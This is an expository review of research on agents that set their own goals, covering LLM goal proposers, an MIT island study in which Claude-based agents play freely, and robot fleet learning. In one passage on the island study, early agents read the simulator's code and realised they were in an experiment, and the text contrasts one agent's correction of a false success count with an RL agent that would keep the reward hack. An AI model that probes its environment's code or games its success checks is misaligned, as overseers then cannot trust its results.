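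An agent that learns its goals from experience will mostly propose goals similar to what it has already seen. IMAGINE, a system from 2020, avoids this by recombining the words in goals it has already learned. An agent that has learned "push the red mug" and "open the blue drawer" could propose "push the blue drawer" without having seen it happen. Colas and colleagues report that this improved exploration and performance on new goals. They also note that agents almost always judge success from a single moment, so even "jump twice" requires added memory, like the cup robot's.

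### Generating environments as well

A goal generator soon runs out of useful goals in a small world, so some researchers generate the worlds too. POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, trained simulated two-legged walkers while randomly changing their obstacle courses. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tested walkers from one course on another. Some of the resulting walkers could cross courses that walkers trained only on those courses could not. But every walker still had the same goal, because all were rewarded for moving forward.

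DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the goals as well. It generated 3D worlds with games whose goals combined statements about whether things were near, on, holding or seeing one another. Just four relations and ten objects give 4 × 10 × 9 = 360 statements, or 720 with their negations, and over 250,000 ways to combine two of them. XLand kept a task for training if the agent seldom scored highly on it but usually did better than a control policy, and the control policy did badly. AdA (2023) used a larger version of XLand and gave the agent a memory that lasted over several attempts. The agent adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. In both systems, the designers chose the relations, so no agent could invent a game that needed a different one.

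In *Kinetix* (2025), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues continued this line of work by training an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. The trained agent could solve some human-designed puzzles without practising them first. After further training, it solved some that an agent trained from scratch never did. In every puzzle, though, the goal was to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. In Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, a language model proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts. The agent improved at unfamiliar games this way, without new human demonstrations.

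### Games that people invented

In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) call the goals in such systems "impoverished" compared with those people make up. To study human goals, they built a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and asked adults recruited online to invent a one-player game with a way of keeping score. They kept 98 games after excluding those that were unclear, were too complex or broke the rules. In one, the player throws a ball at a wall and scores a point for each catch.

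The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing to calculate the score, so the program could serve as a reward function. The programs can also express goals that unfold over time, such as throwing a ball against the wall and then catching it.

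The games combined familiar pieces in new ways. The five most common structures accounted for almost half of all uses, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. Several games involved stacking blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system to generate new games. They made corrupted copies of the human games by replacing random parts, and trained a scoring function on 89 features of each game's program to rate the originals above the copies. An evolutionary search then made random changes to games and sorted the results into cells by type of play. The search kept a new game if its cell was empty or if it scored higher than the game already there. The researchers call a generated game *matched* if its cell also contained a human game, and *unmatched* otherwise.

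A second group of 100 people rated human and generated games on a five-point scale, without knowing which were which. These are some of the average ratings, from the 2024 preprint by Davidson and colleagues:

| Quality | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
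| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Davidson and colleagues found no significant difference between human and matched games on any quality, but their conclusion that people couldn't tell them apart is slightly too strong. Their estimate of the difference in human-likeness is so imprecise that the true difference could be about half as large as the one between human and unmatched games. The raters often disagreed with one another. They also read every game, including the human ones, in a description that GPT-4 had written from the program, which may have hidden some differences.

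The matched games differed from their human counterparts, and in most cases fewer than half of the relevant moments of play counted towards both games. The program did worse when it had no human example to stay close to. In one unmatched game, the player must throw golf balls into a bin but loses four points for each one that lands there. The scoring function also gave higher scores to typical games. People tended to find higher-scoring games easier to understand and more fun, but less creative.

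No agent learned to play any of the games, so the study is more informative about proposing goals than about pursuing them. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) comes closer to using such programs as rewards. Its method turns a written goal, such as potting the 9-ball without touching a cushion, into a program that reports success and gives partial credit for the share of conditions met. If that goal is split into two conditions, a player who never hits the ball still gets half credit, because the ball touches no cushion. A person also has to supply the goal.

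### Whether inventing goals is part of RL

Gershman's proposal is the clearest case for treating goal invention as one more thing that RL can do. He describes an agent with two levels, one that chooses a goal and one that pursues it, and suggests that both should maximise *expected prediction error*:

U = V − V̂

V is the return the agent would get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ (V-hat) is the return it currently expects. If the robot expects 0.5 from the drawer and could get 0.7, U is 0.2. U is 0 for a mug that it already slides perfectly, and for a lamp that it can't reach and doesn't expect to reach. An agent that picks its own rewards could cheat by declaring every state a success, but it would soon come to expect those rewards, and U would fall to 0.

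Gershman shows that any agent with these two levels is equivalent to an ordinary RL agent with a larger state, so choosing goals doesn't require new mathematics. He also thinks the idea explains why children in Chu and Schulz's experiments jumped for pencils and walked round the spiral, since these choices had less predictable results and the children could learn more about their own abilities from them. He worked out this explanation after the results were known, and he admits that his framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. The agent would have to predict how much better it will do than it expects, which is hard to know before it has tried.

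There is some evidence that RL can handle the choice of goals. Colas and colleagues describe two systems in which one policy proposes goals for another and earns a reward when the goals are neither too easy nor impossible. But such a policy selects from goals it can already describe. Similarly, in the main version of Gershman's model, a goal is a state in a state space that somebody has defined.

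Others think the inventive part lies outside RL. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue that it isn't enough to define every goal as maximising future reward, either for people who give goals to machines or for agents that propose their own. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) suggests that an agent's goal may determine how it divides the world into states as well as what it values. A child who decides the floor is lava starts to care about the gaps between cushions, which didn't matter before. In ordinary RL, a designer decides what the state includes before the agent has any goals. The game generator also fits this view, because it learned from human examples and used evolutionary search rather than RL.

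The two views are closer than they seem. RL works well for practising goals, and an agent can use it to learn to choose among them, but in the systems described here the range of possible goals came from a designer's list, a network trained on observations, or other people's games. RL might still be able to produce that range itself, and children don't start from nothing either. A better test would be to let an agent add new kinds of statement to its goal language, have it practise the games it invents, and measure whether the practice helps with later tasks that someone else chose.

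## Using a language model as the source of goals

Davidson and colleagues' game generator learned what makes a good game from 98 human examples. A *large language model* (LLM), a network that learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, learns from far more examples of what people thought worth doing, including recipes, game guides and travel diaries. This could help with a weakness of novelty bonuses, which reward details that nobody cares about. A robot rewarded for novelty can keep finding new ways to scatter rice on a kitchen floor, but an LLM asked for something to do in a kitchen is more likely to suggest making tea.

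### Proposing goals, filtering them and judging success

ELLM, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an LLM to decide what an agent should earn reward for. A program describes the agent's surroundings in words, and the LLM suggests things to do there. The program also describes what the agent has just done, and the agent earns a reward if this description is close enough in meaning to a suggestion:

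r = sim(description, suggestion) if sim > T, and 0 otherwise

Here sim measures how similar two sentences are, with a maximum of 1, and T is a threshold the designer picks. Suppose T is 0.9 and the LLM has suggested "put the mug in the sink". The description "place mug in sink" might score 0.95 and give the agent a reward of 0.95, while "place mug on floor" might score 0.6 and give no reward. The agent can be rewarded for each suggestion only once per episode, so it has to move on. Impossible suggestions do little harm because the agent never gets a reward for them.

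In Crafter, ELLM agents reached roughly twice as many achievements per episode as agents with novelty bonuses such as RND and APT. The ELLM agents also usually did as well or better on later tasks. But someone had to write a program to describe the world in words, and the agent could get no reward for a discovery that the program could not describe.

OMNI (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to filter out uninteresting goals, which can take up most of an agent's practice when it chooses goals by learning progress. Suppose a robot's success rate is rising by 30 points on opening a drawer, and by 5 points on each of 60 nearly identical goals, such as sliding a mug to 20 cm or to 21 cm. If the robot divides its practice in proportion to progress, the drawer gets 30/330, or 9%. OMNI tells an LLM which goals the agent can already reach, asks which of the others are interesting, and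 gives the rest almost no weight. If the LLM selects the drawer and only one of the mug goals, the drawer's share rises to 30/35, or 86%. Agents trained with this filter did better than agents guided by learning progress alone. In a 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, the LLM also writes the code for new environments.

In Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed each task in Minecraft based on the player's inventory, surroundings, and earlier successes and failures. It then wrote a short program to do the task, and Voyager used a separate GPT-4 prompt to check whether the program had worked. Successful programs were saved in a library for reuse. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier LLM agents, without any change to GPT-4's weights. Replacing GPT-4's sequence of tasks with a random one reduced the number of items by 93%. Part of that advantage probably came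 from guides written by Minecraft players, which GPT-4 had almost certainly been trained on.

MAGELLAN (Gaven and colleagues, 2025) estimates learning progress, which is slow to measure directly when an agent has thousands of goals and must attempt each one many times. It trains an LLM agent with RL and teaches it to predict its own chance of success from the wording of a goal. The estimated progress is the current prediction minus an older one. Because the predictions are based on wording, an agent that gets better at growing carrots will also predict more success with tomatoes before it has tried growing any. The researchers tested this in a text-based world where most goals were impossible. When they changed the set of goals during training, MAGELLAN was the only one of the methods tested that led the agent to master all the reachable goals. The designers still wrote the goals, and the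 LLM was used to generalize between similar ones.

Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 on its Gemini model and first trained it partly on recordings of people playing video games. The agent then practises unfamiliar games on tasks that a language model proposes and scores, and the scored attempts become training data for its next version. Any scoring mistakes also enter the training data, as they do when vision-language models judge robots.

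In all these systems, a person either supplied the goals or programmed a step that prompts the model for them. Voyager's prompt, for instance, included the aim of making as many diverse discoveries as possible. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) dropped that step and told agents to do what they wanted. The agents had a memory but no world to explore. They ran long projects, investigated their own thinking, or theorised about their own nature, depending largely on the model.

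### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT tested such agents in a simulated world. They built an agent called Eko from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. They gave it a simulated body and a folder of text files, and put 13 copies on separate but identical islands for 30 hours each.

The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, including two high points called the Peak and the Spire. Eko can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. It receives a text list of every object's name, position, size, shape and colour, but no pictures.

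Each run opened with the single word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, the software automatically prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. One file held a diary of events and another held facts and techniques. The model's weights didn't change, so an agent could carry information from one hour to the next only through these files.

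The resets saved memory, and without them the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers also had to seal off each agent, because in early runs some agents read the code that defined the island and some worked out that they were in an experiment.

### What the agents did

In its first hour, Agent 9 decided to climb the Spire and failed. It later carried the rock to a neighbouring platform, stacked two cubes on it and jumped across. Over the following hours, it spelled its name in cubes, set up ten more as bowling pins and used the ring as a basketball hoop. After accidentally throwing the ring into the ocean, it built a heart as a memorial. Agent 1 arranged eight cubes in a circle and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground, as children do when they cross a dining room without touching the floor.

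Each agent developed its own habits. Agent 12 spent most of its 30 hours laying out figures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of an hour, it read the list of figures it had already made and chose one that wasn't on it.

Agent 10's goal was to juggle two cubes. Its program reported 50 perfect rounds in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come back down, and the agent found that it had mostly been grabbing each cube again just after letting go. It cancelled the record, added a pause between catches and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds. An RL agent with a reward for each catch would have been rewarded for keeping the faulty version. Agent 10 instead corrected its own test of success, which few of the autotelic agents in earlier research could do.

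Cloos and colleagues find four features that this behaviour shares with classic accounts of play in people and animals: the agents invented rules, returned to activities in new forms, pretended that objects were other things, and pursued goals for their own sake, often changing or dropping them. An LLM that searched the records for these features found 495 episodes in the 13 runs. The set-up probably produced some of the variety, since the hourly reset removed each construction and left the agent with a written list of what it had already done.

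### A technique the designers didn't know about

In its sixth hour, Agent 1 discovered that jumping affected how high it could throw a cube. A cube thrown straight up from a standing position had reached a height of 19.6, but one thrown during a jump reached 32.2, about 6 more than the agent had predicted. The agent guessed that the cube was picking up some of the speed of the agent's body. If so, a throw on the way down should go lower than a standing throw, even though the agent would release the cube from higher up. The agent tried this, and the cube reached only 16.3.

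This was a well-chosen test. A higher release point could explain the first surprise but not the second. In the simulator, the velocity of a thrown object is

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v_body

where s is the speed of the throw (at most 10 metres a second), d is its direction, u points straight up, and v_body is the agent's own velocity. A full-power throw straight up starts at 10 + 6 = 16 metres a second if the agent is standing. It starts at 19.5 if the agent is rising at 10 metres a second, and at 12.5 if the agent is falling at the same speed.

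Six of the 13 agents worked out that thrown objects inherit the thrower's speed and ran a test that supported it. The designers hadn't known about this rule, because another LLM, GPT-5.5, had added it without being asked while writing the simulator's code. The rule is already known from real physics, where a ball thrown from a moving car also keeps the car's speed, so the agents may have been checking whether a familiar law applied on the island.

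The agents were less careful elsewhere. Agent 1 said the optimal delay between jumping and throwing was 0.1 seconds, although it hadn't tried a shorter one. One agent attributed the ring's long flights to aerodynamics, although the island has no aerodynamics.

### Whether the experience helped later

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks and an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to 13 new agents that used the same model but had empty notes.

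| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

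The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that new cubes appear when the rock hits something hard enough. The designers included this rule to see whether agents would find it, and almost all of the experienced agents did.

To check that the notes made the difference, Cloos and colleagues deleted one piece of knowledge at a time from three agents' files. Without its notes on the rock, agent 2 went from six towers to two, but its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes to land its first block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the task that allowed climbing, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

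The researchers chose these three agents and ran each version only five times per task. With five runs per version, the lowest p-value their test can give is 2/252, or about 0.008, which occurs when every run of one version scores higher than every run of the other. A standard correction for the 12 comparisons (three agents on four tasks) would require a p-value below about 0.004, so no result could pass. The effects are still convincing because they were large and mostly appeared where the missing note should matter.

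The agents' notes also preserved mistakes. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifts the body, and added that climbing was a dead end. It never stood on a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the tests, although other agents regularly jumped onto them. Agent 7 wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this advice from its notes significantly improved its score for the tallest tower. Like the adults in Gopnik's block experiment, these agents avoided the actions that would have corrected their mistakes.

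The comparison with fresh agents shows that 30 hours on the island helped, but not that play was the best use of that time. The study had no third group that spent the same time on assigned tasks, or that was told to test every object and write down the results, and such a group might have learned more. The later tests used the same island and objects, so they show that the agents remembered useful facts about that place, but not whether the experience would help on a different island.

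The behavior of one fresh agent over an hour supports aimless activity better than the averages do. The agent was asked to build as many five-block towers as possible. It built two, concluded that this was the maximum, and started trying things it hadn't done yet. While handling the rock, it noticed a new cube, so it threw the rock hard to see whether the impact would create more. It did, and the agent finished with at least five towers.

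### Other models and a shorter prompt

The prompt had encouraged exploration. A file called SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of learning new things, and another instruction called it "a being living in your world". The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

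This makes it unlikely that the description of Eko's character caused most of the behaviour, but five agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The shorter version also kept the memory files, which include instructions to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. According to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026), Norelli was struck by Eko's scientific attitude and compared it to the way babies explore. Some of that attitude may have come from the instructions in the memory files.

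The choice of model made a much larger difference. The researchers gave the full prompt to five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Runs | Episodes of play found | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

Eight of the 13 agents on Opus reported reaching the Spire, compared with one of the ten on other models. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or editing their files. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the assistant may explain part of the difference. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high for play as the smaller Haiku 4.5 over ten hours. That score adds up all of an agent's episodes, so it rises with both how much the agent does and how playful each episode is. The judge was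 also an Anthropic model, although the researchers had removed the model names from the records.

### Play, imitation and what the model already knew

The text listing helped the agents a great deal by giving them the exact position of every object, so they didn't have to recognise anything. The names also hinted at goals. The tallest object was called a "Spire", and a language model's training text includes many stories in which people climb such things. Repeating the experiment with labels like "object 14" would show how much the names mattered.

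Cloos and colleagues make a case about behaviour and say they haven't identified the mechanisms that produce it. In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos went further and argued that because the agents' play made them more competent at new tasks, it shares some causal mechanisms with play in humans and animals. The deletions don't support a claim that strong. They show that an agent does better with a useful note, but the note would work equally well if the agent had written it during an assigned task or a person had typed it in.

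Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was more cautious. She told *MIT Technology Review* that she was impressed and thought the models might really be playing, but wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*. Repeating Schulz and Bonawitz's two-lever experiment with agents could provide it. If the agents that had only seen the levers move together explored them more than the others did, they would be responding to what they didn't know, as the children did. If both groups went straight to building a heart, imitation would be the better explanation.

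*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives a general reason to suspect imitation. It compares large models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out, and argues against treating such a model as an intelligent agent that learns about the world as a child does. Eko's activities fit this description well, since basketball, bowling, juggling, the constellations and building a memorial are all human inventions.

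The agents' knowledge of the island can't have come from human culture, because no text described the island. They had to discover for themselves that the rock makes cubes and which route leads up the Spire. Cloos and colleagues therefore argue that the agents were not simply replaying examples from training. That is right about the facts the agents learned, but it doesn't show that their goals were original. Children also borrow goals, for example when they play hopscotch. But an eleven-month-old will drop a toy that seemed to defy gravity before having heard much about experiments, whereas Eko learned from human text before it had a world to try things in.

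A broader reply to Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues is that newer models do more than pass on what people know. *Reasoning models*, which developers train with RL to work through problems step by step, now produce mathematical results that nobody had written down. An earlier system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), combined LLMs with automatic scoring and found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method known since 1969 had needed 49. These results count against the idea that LLMs can only transmit existing knowledge, and they suggest that RL supplies part of what imitation lacks. They are weaker evidence that LLMs can invent goals, since people usually choose the problem and a proof or a program can check the answer.

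RL had also played a part in the island study. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Norelli told *MIT Technology Review* that the missing piece in AI was a machine that learns by itself, without an outside intelligence providing demonstrations or rewards. The agents did learn this way during their 30 hours on the island, but the model inside them had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing and then with rewards. Its habit of setting a goal, testing a plan and trying again after a failure could come from either kind of training. Cloos and colleagues didn't test a version of the same model from before its RL training, so their results don't show whether an agent could play like this without it.

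## Training one policy on a fleet of robots

Cloos and colleagues' island was a simulation, so they could run 13 copies of it at once. A physical robot learns in real time, so developers who want to gather experience faster have to add robots. In *fleet learning*, many robots pool their experience to train one policy, which then goes back to all of them.

Suppose a robot makes one attempt at a task every 30 seconds. A million attempts would take it 30 million seconds, or about 347 days of continuous running. A hundred robots would make the same number of attempts in about three and a half days.

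A fleet divides the wait by the number of robots, but it doesn't make a task easier to explore. In the mug task, each extra choice made the wait four times as long, so a hundred robots would make up for just over three extra choices (4³ = 64). Developers therefore start their fleets with policies that already succeed fairly often.

Real fleets are also slower than this example. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots packed phones into boxes for a working day and made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours. At that rate, the fleet would need 102 working days to make a million attempts, and one robot working the same hours every day would need about 27 years.

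### Three early fleets

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google had 6 to 14 robot arms grasp objects for two months. The arms made over 800,000 attempts and automatically checked whether each one had worked. A network trained on these attempts predicted how likely a grasp was to succeed if the gripper moved in a given direction and then closed. Two to five times a second, the robot looked at the scene, compared many possible movements and made the one most likely to succeed.

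The arms started with identical hardware, but their fingers wore down differently and each camera stood in a slightly different place. These differences helped, because a network trained on images from many camera positions doesn't depend on any one of them. A single robot running for longer would not have provided the same variety.

Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied a version of Q-learning to 580,000 grasps by seven robot arms. An arm earned a reward of 1 for lifting an object above a certain height and lost 0.05 for each step it took. Q-learning has to find the best next action, which is easy with four actions but hard for a gripper that can move any distance in any direction. QT-Opt samples 64 movements, keeps the 6 with the highest estimated values, and then samples 64 more that resemble them. After several weeks of practice, the arms succeeded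 in 96% of grasps on objects that were not used in training.

In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) deployed a fleet of robots outside the laboratory to move misplaced rubbish between the recycling, compost and landfill trays of office waste stations. Twenty robots practised in "robot classrooms", where staff kept supplying rubbish, and produced 540,000 episodes in four months. Another 23 worked in three office buildings and produced 32,500 episodes in 14 months. Each classroom robot produced about 67 times as many episodes per month as each office robot, partly because the pandemic had left the offices half empty.

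In test scenes based on the offices, the final policy sorted 84% of the misplaced objects. In the actual offices, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by just over half while few people were around, and by 39% after more people returned. These figures measure different things, and the policy changed over the two years, but the offices were clearly harder. Staff left overflowing bins and packaging too large for the gripper, and training in the classrooms had not prepared the robots for either.

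### Starting with a policy that sometimes works

Herzog and colleagues began with a hand-written script that picked up an object about 20% of the time. The script couldn't sort waste, but it gave the learning algorithm some successes. They then trained the policy on 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from grasping anything to moving a misplaced object to the right tray. A robot that can grasp reliably will sometimes drop an object in the right tray by luck and can learn from that.

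They also trained the policy in simulation, where it could make many attempts without breaking anything. But a simulator contains only what engineers put in it, and crumpled crisp packets are hard to simulate. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the objects, compared with 84% for one that also had the real experience. A vision model trained on labelled pictures normally gave the robots an extra image marking each misplaced object and its correct tray. Without that image the policy sorted only 59%, so the fleet's experience helped less than the knowledge people had supplied by labelling pictures.

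Most recent systems start from human demonstrations instead. Developers train a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained first on over 100,000 hours of real-world movements, many recorded with handheld grippers, and then on about 10,000 hours chosen to adapt it to robots and to commands worded like speech. The 96-robot fleet would need about 150 working days to record 100,000 hours.

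Demonstrations largely remove the exploration problem, because they show the robot a way of doing the job that works. But small errors add up. A robot that puts a shirt down slightly crooked is in a situation that a skilled demonstrator never got into, so it has no example of how to recover. A robot trained on demonstrations also tends to be no faster or more reliable than the people it copies. Practice on real robots is meant to fix both problems.

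### Attempts, verdicts and resets

Once the robots have a policy, they collect attempts at different speeds. In the phone-packing run, some robots typically took 0.6 minutes per attempt and others 4.2, so each robot worked at its own pace and sent off an attempt once someone had labelled it. Replaying the day's records showed that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every robot had waited for the slowest before each update.

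A person or a program has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The QT-Opt arms dropped the object and compared camera images. That check is reliable and needs no human judge, but it works only for grasping. People judged the attempts in the waste-sorting, laundry and phone-packing studies. A vision-language model could do some of this judging, but it might reward failed attempts.

Amin and colleagues turn the verdict into a reward that also favours speed. Each step subtracts 1, success adds nothing, and failure subtracts a large extra penalty. If the penalty is 1,000, a success after 100 steps scores −100, a success after 200 steps scores −200, and a failure after 100 steps scores −1,100.

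A grasping arm resets the scene itself when it drops the object, but someone has to take a packed phone out of its box before the next attempt. Operators did the resets for all 96 robots, and about 65 robots were working at any one time outside the lunch break. Amin and colleagues suggest that robots could eventually plan their own resets, which would save a lot of labour.

People can also take control during an attempt. In the *HG-DAgger* method, an expert watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong, and shows it how to recover. The policy learns to imitate these corrections, which cover situations that demonstrations miss, but each expert can watch only a limited number of robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, adding robots stopped improving HG-DAgger's results on two tasks and worsened them on a third, possibly because the experts couldn't keep up. Amin and colleagues note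 that taking over also disrupts the robot's work and that even experts correct inconsistently. They use corrections for large mistakes and leave speed and fine detail to RL.

### Retraining the policy and sending it back

A central computer then has to turn this mixture of successes, failures and corrections into a better policy. *SOP* (2026) describes a fleet system that can do this with either HG-DAgger or RL, so the way robots pool their experience doesn't determine how they learn from it.

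RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues introduced, trains a second network to predict how many steps remain before success. It then checks whether a stretch of actions did better than the network expected. Suppose the network predicts 50 more steps, and 10 steps later it predicts only 30. The robot has gained 10 steps:

advantage = −10 + (−30) − (−50) = 10

RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the policy on all the actions with their labels. This lets the policy learn from the good parts of a failed attempt as well as from successes. RECAP always labels human corrections "positive", which assumes that the experts got them right. When the robot is performing a task, the policy always receives the label "positive".

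*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses a simpler method, called FERT. The policy imitates only the fleet's successful attempts, and the failures determine which parts of those attempts it trains on most. After each failure, the system takes up to three seconds of video from just before the end, finds about ten similar stretches in successful attempts by any of the robots, and trains the policy on those stretches more often. For example, if one robot fumbles the charger, the policy trains more on stretches where robots placed it properly.

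This selection matters a great deal. With 16 robots, FERT raised success at packing phones from 79.2% to 86.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. When the policy imitated all successes equally, it succeeded only 64.2% of the time, worse than before the extra training. FERT looks more like imitation than RL, but the difference is small, because a policy that copies its own successes is in effect learning from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The paper proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, a small enough update of this kind makes success more likely.

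Developers must also choose between learning from logs and learning while the robots are deployed. Herzog and colleagues collected experience for a week, retrained on all their data, and deployed the new policy. Amin and colleagues also trained in batches. Batch training is easier to organise and leaves time for testing, but the robots keep making mistakes already recorded in the logs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, kept training while 16 robots worked, and sent them a new version every 50 training steps. Their policy scored 0.88 after learning from stored data and 0.95 after four hours of live learning. Part of that gain probably came from the roughly 60 extra robot-hours of data, which batch training could also have used.

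Very frequent updates can also lower the success rate. For FERT with 16 robots, sending out a new policy every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. Chance could easily explain the gap between 500 and 1,500 steps, but not the gap between 500 and 100.

The last step is to test the new policy before the whole fleet uses it. In their classroom experiments, Herzog and colleagues switched to a new policy only if it did better than the old one. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports final tests on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 attempts on each. Such a test can reveal whether a policy has only adapted to the quirks of particular machines. But it takes hours, so a developer who updates the fleet every few minutes can't test every version this way.

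### Results from 2025 and 2026

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained a model called π∗0.6 (pronounced "pi star") to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made a total of 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. With a limit of 200 seconds per item, the 600 attempts took at most about 33 robot-hours, a tiny amount compared with the demonstrations the model started from.

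Gains were larger on harder tasks. Practice on the robots more than doubled the hourly output for espresso and for a wider range of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly needed 1,920 attempts, and output fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

The company also says that its robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging. The paper supports these claims with videos but gives no count of successes and failures for them, so these demonstrations are weaker evidence than the timed trials.

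Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the robot maker AgiBot, trained a single policy for eight tasks. Four involved restocking shelves and fridges in a shop, and the other four were making tea, juice and cocktails, and packing shoes. The policy's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for training on demonstrations alone and 0.85 for both HG-DAgger and the team's own version of RECAP.

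The paper reports this as a 95% success rate, which overstates performance on the four long tasks. Judges scored those step by step, giving half a mark for a step that had a minor flaw or needed a second try, and the average was 0.91. If a task had six steps and each went perfectly 91% of the time, independently of the others, only 57% of attempts would be perfect. The real figure could be higher or lower, because mistakes tend to cluster and half marks obscure how often a step failed.

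*Learning from Fleet Experience* counted only complete successes and based each reported figure on 120 attempts. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task.

| Task | Robots in training | Before fleet practice | After fleet practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charge a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
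| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The gain on the flower task is one fewer failure, but the other gains are substantial. People contributed more to the final success rates than the table suggests. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%, human corrections raised it to 81.0%, and the robots' own experience raised it to 97.3%. The trained policies also did better, by an average of 16.7 percentage points, than people controlling the same robots remotely, although those people would surely have packed a phone more reliably with their own hands.

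Larger fleets generally produced better policies, but practice with only eight robots made the policies worse at packing phones and assembling stools. Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet, so more robots always meant more data. We therefore can't tell whether 96 robots working for one day learn more than one robot working for 96 days.

Although both 2026 papers describe their robots as learning during deployment, the researchers chose the tasks, and staff stood by to reset the scenes or take over. These conditions were quite different from leaving robots with customers. All these results also come from teams testing their own methods. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, RECAP scored 75.0% at packing phones, below the policy it started from, whereas its inventors found large gains on their own tasks. Teams seldom tune a rival's method as carefully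 as their own, so this difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

### How much of this is exploration

Most of these robots refine tasks that people have already shown them. Amin and colleagues call their system's exploration "largely greedy" because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find anything new. Herzog and colleagues write that they "sidestep exploration" with scripts, simulation and easier tasks. The "play data" in Wang and colleagues' training set comes from people guiding the robot into situations where it tends to fail.

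FERT is useful for refining a policy that already works and for little else, because it needs successes to imitate. A policy that succeeds 79% of the time would produce about 7,800 successes in the 9,834 attempts of the phone-packing run. If its chance of success were one in a million, the same run would have about a 1% chance of producing even one.

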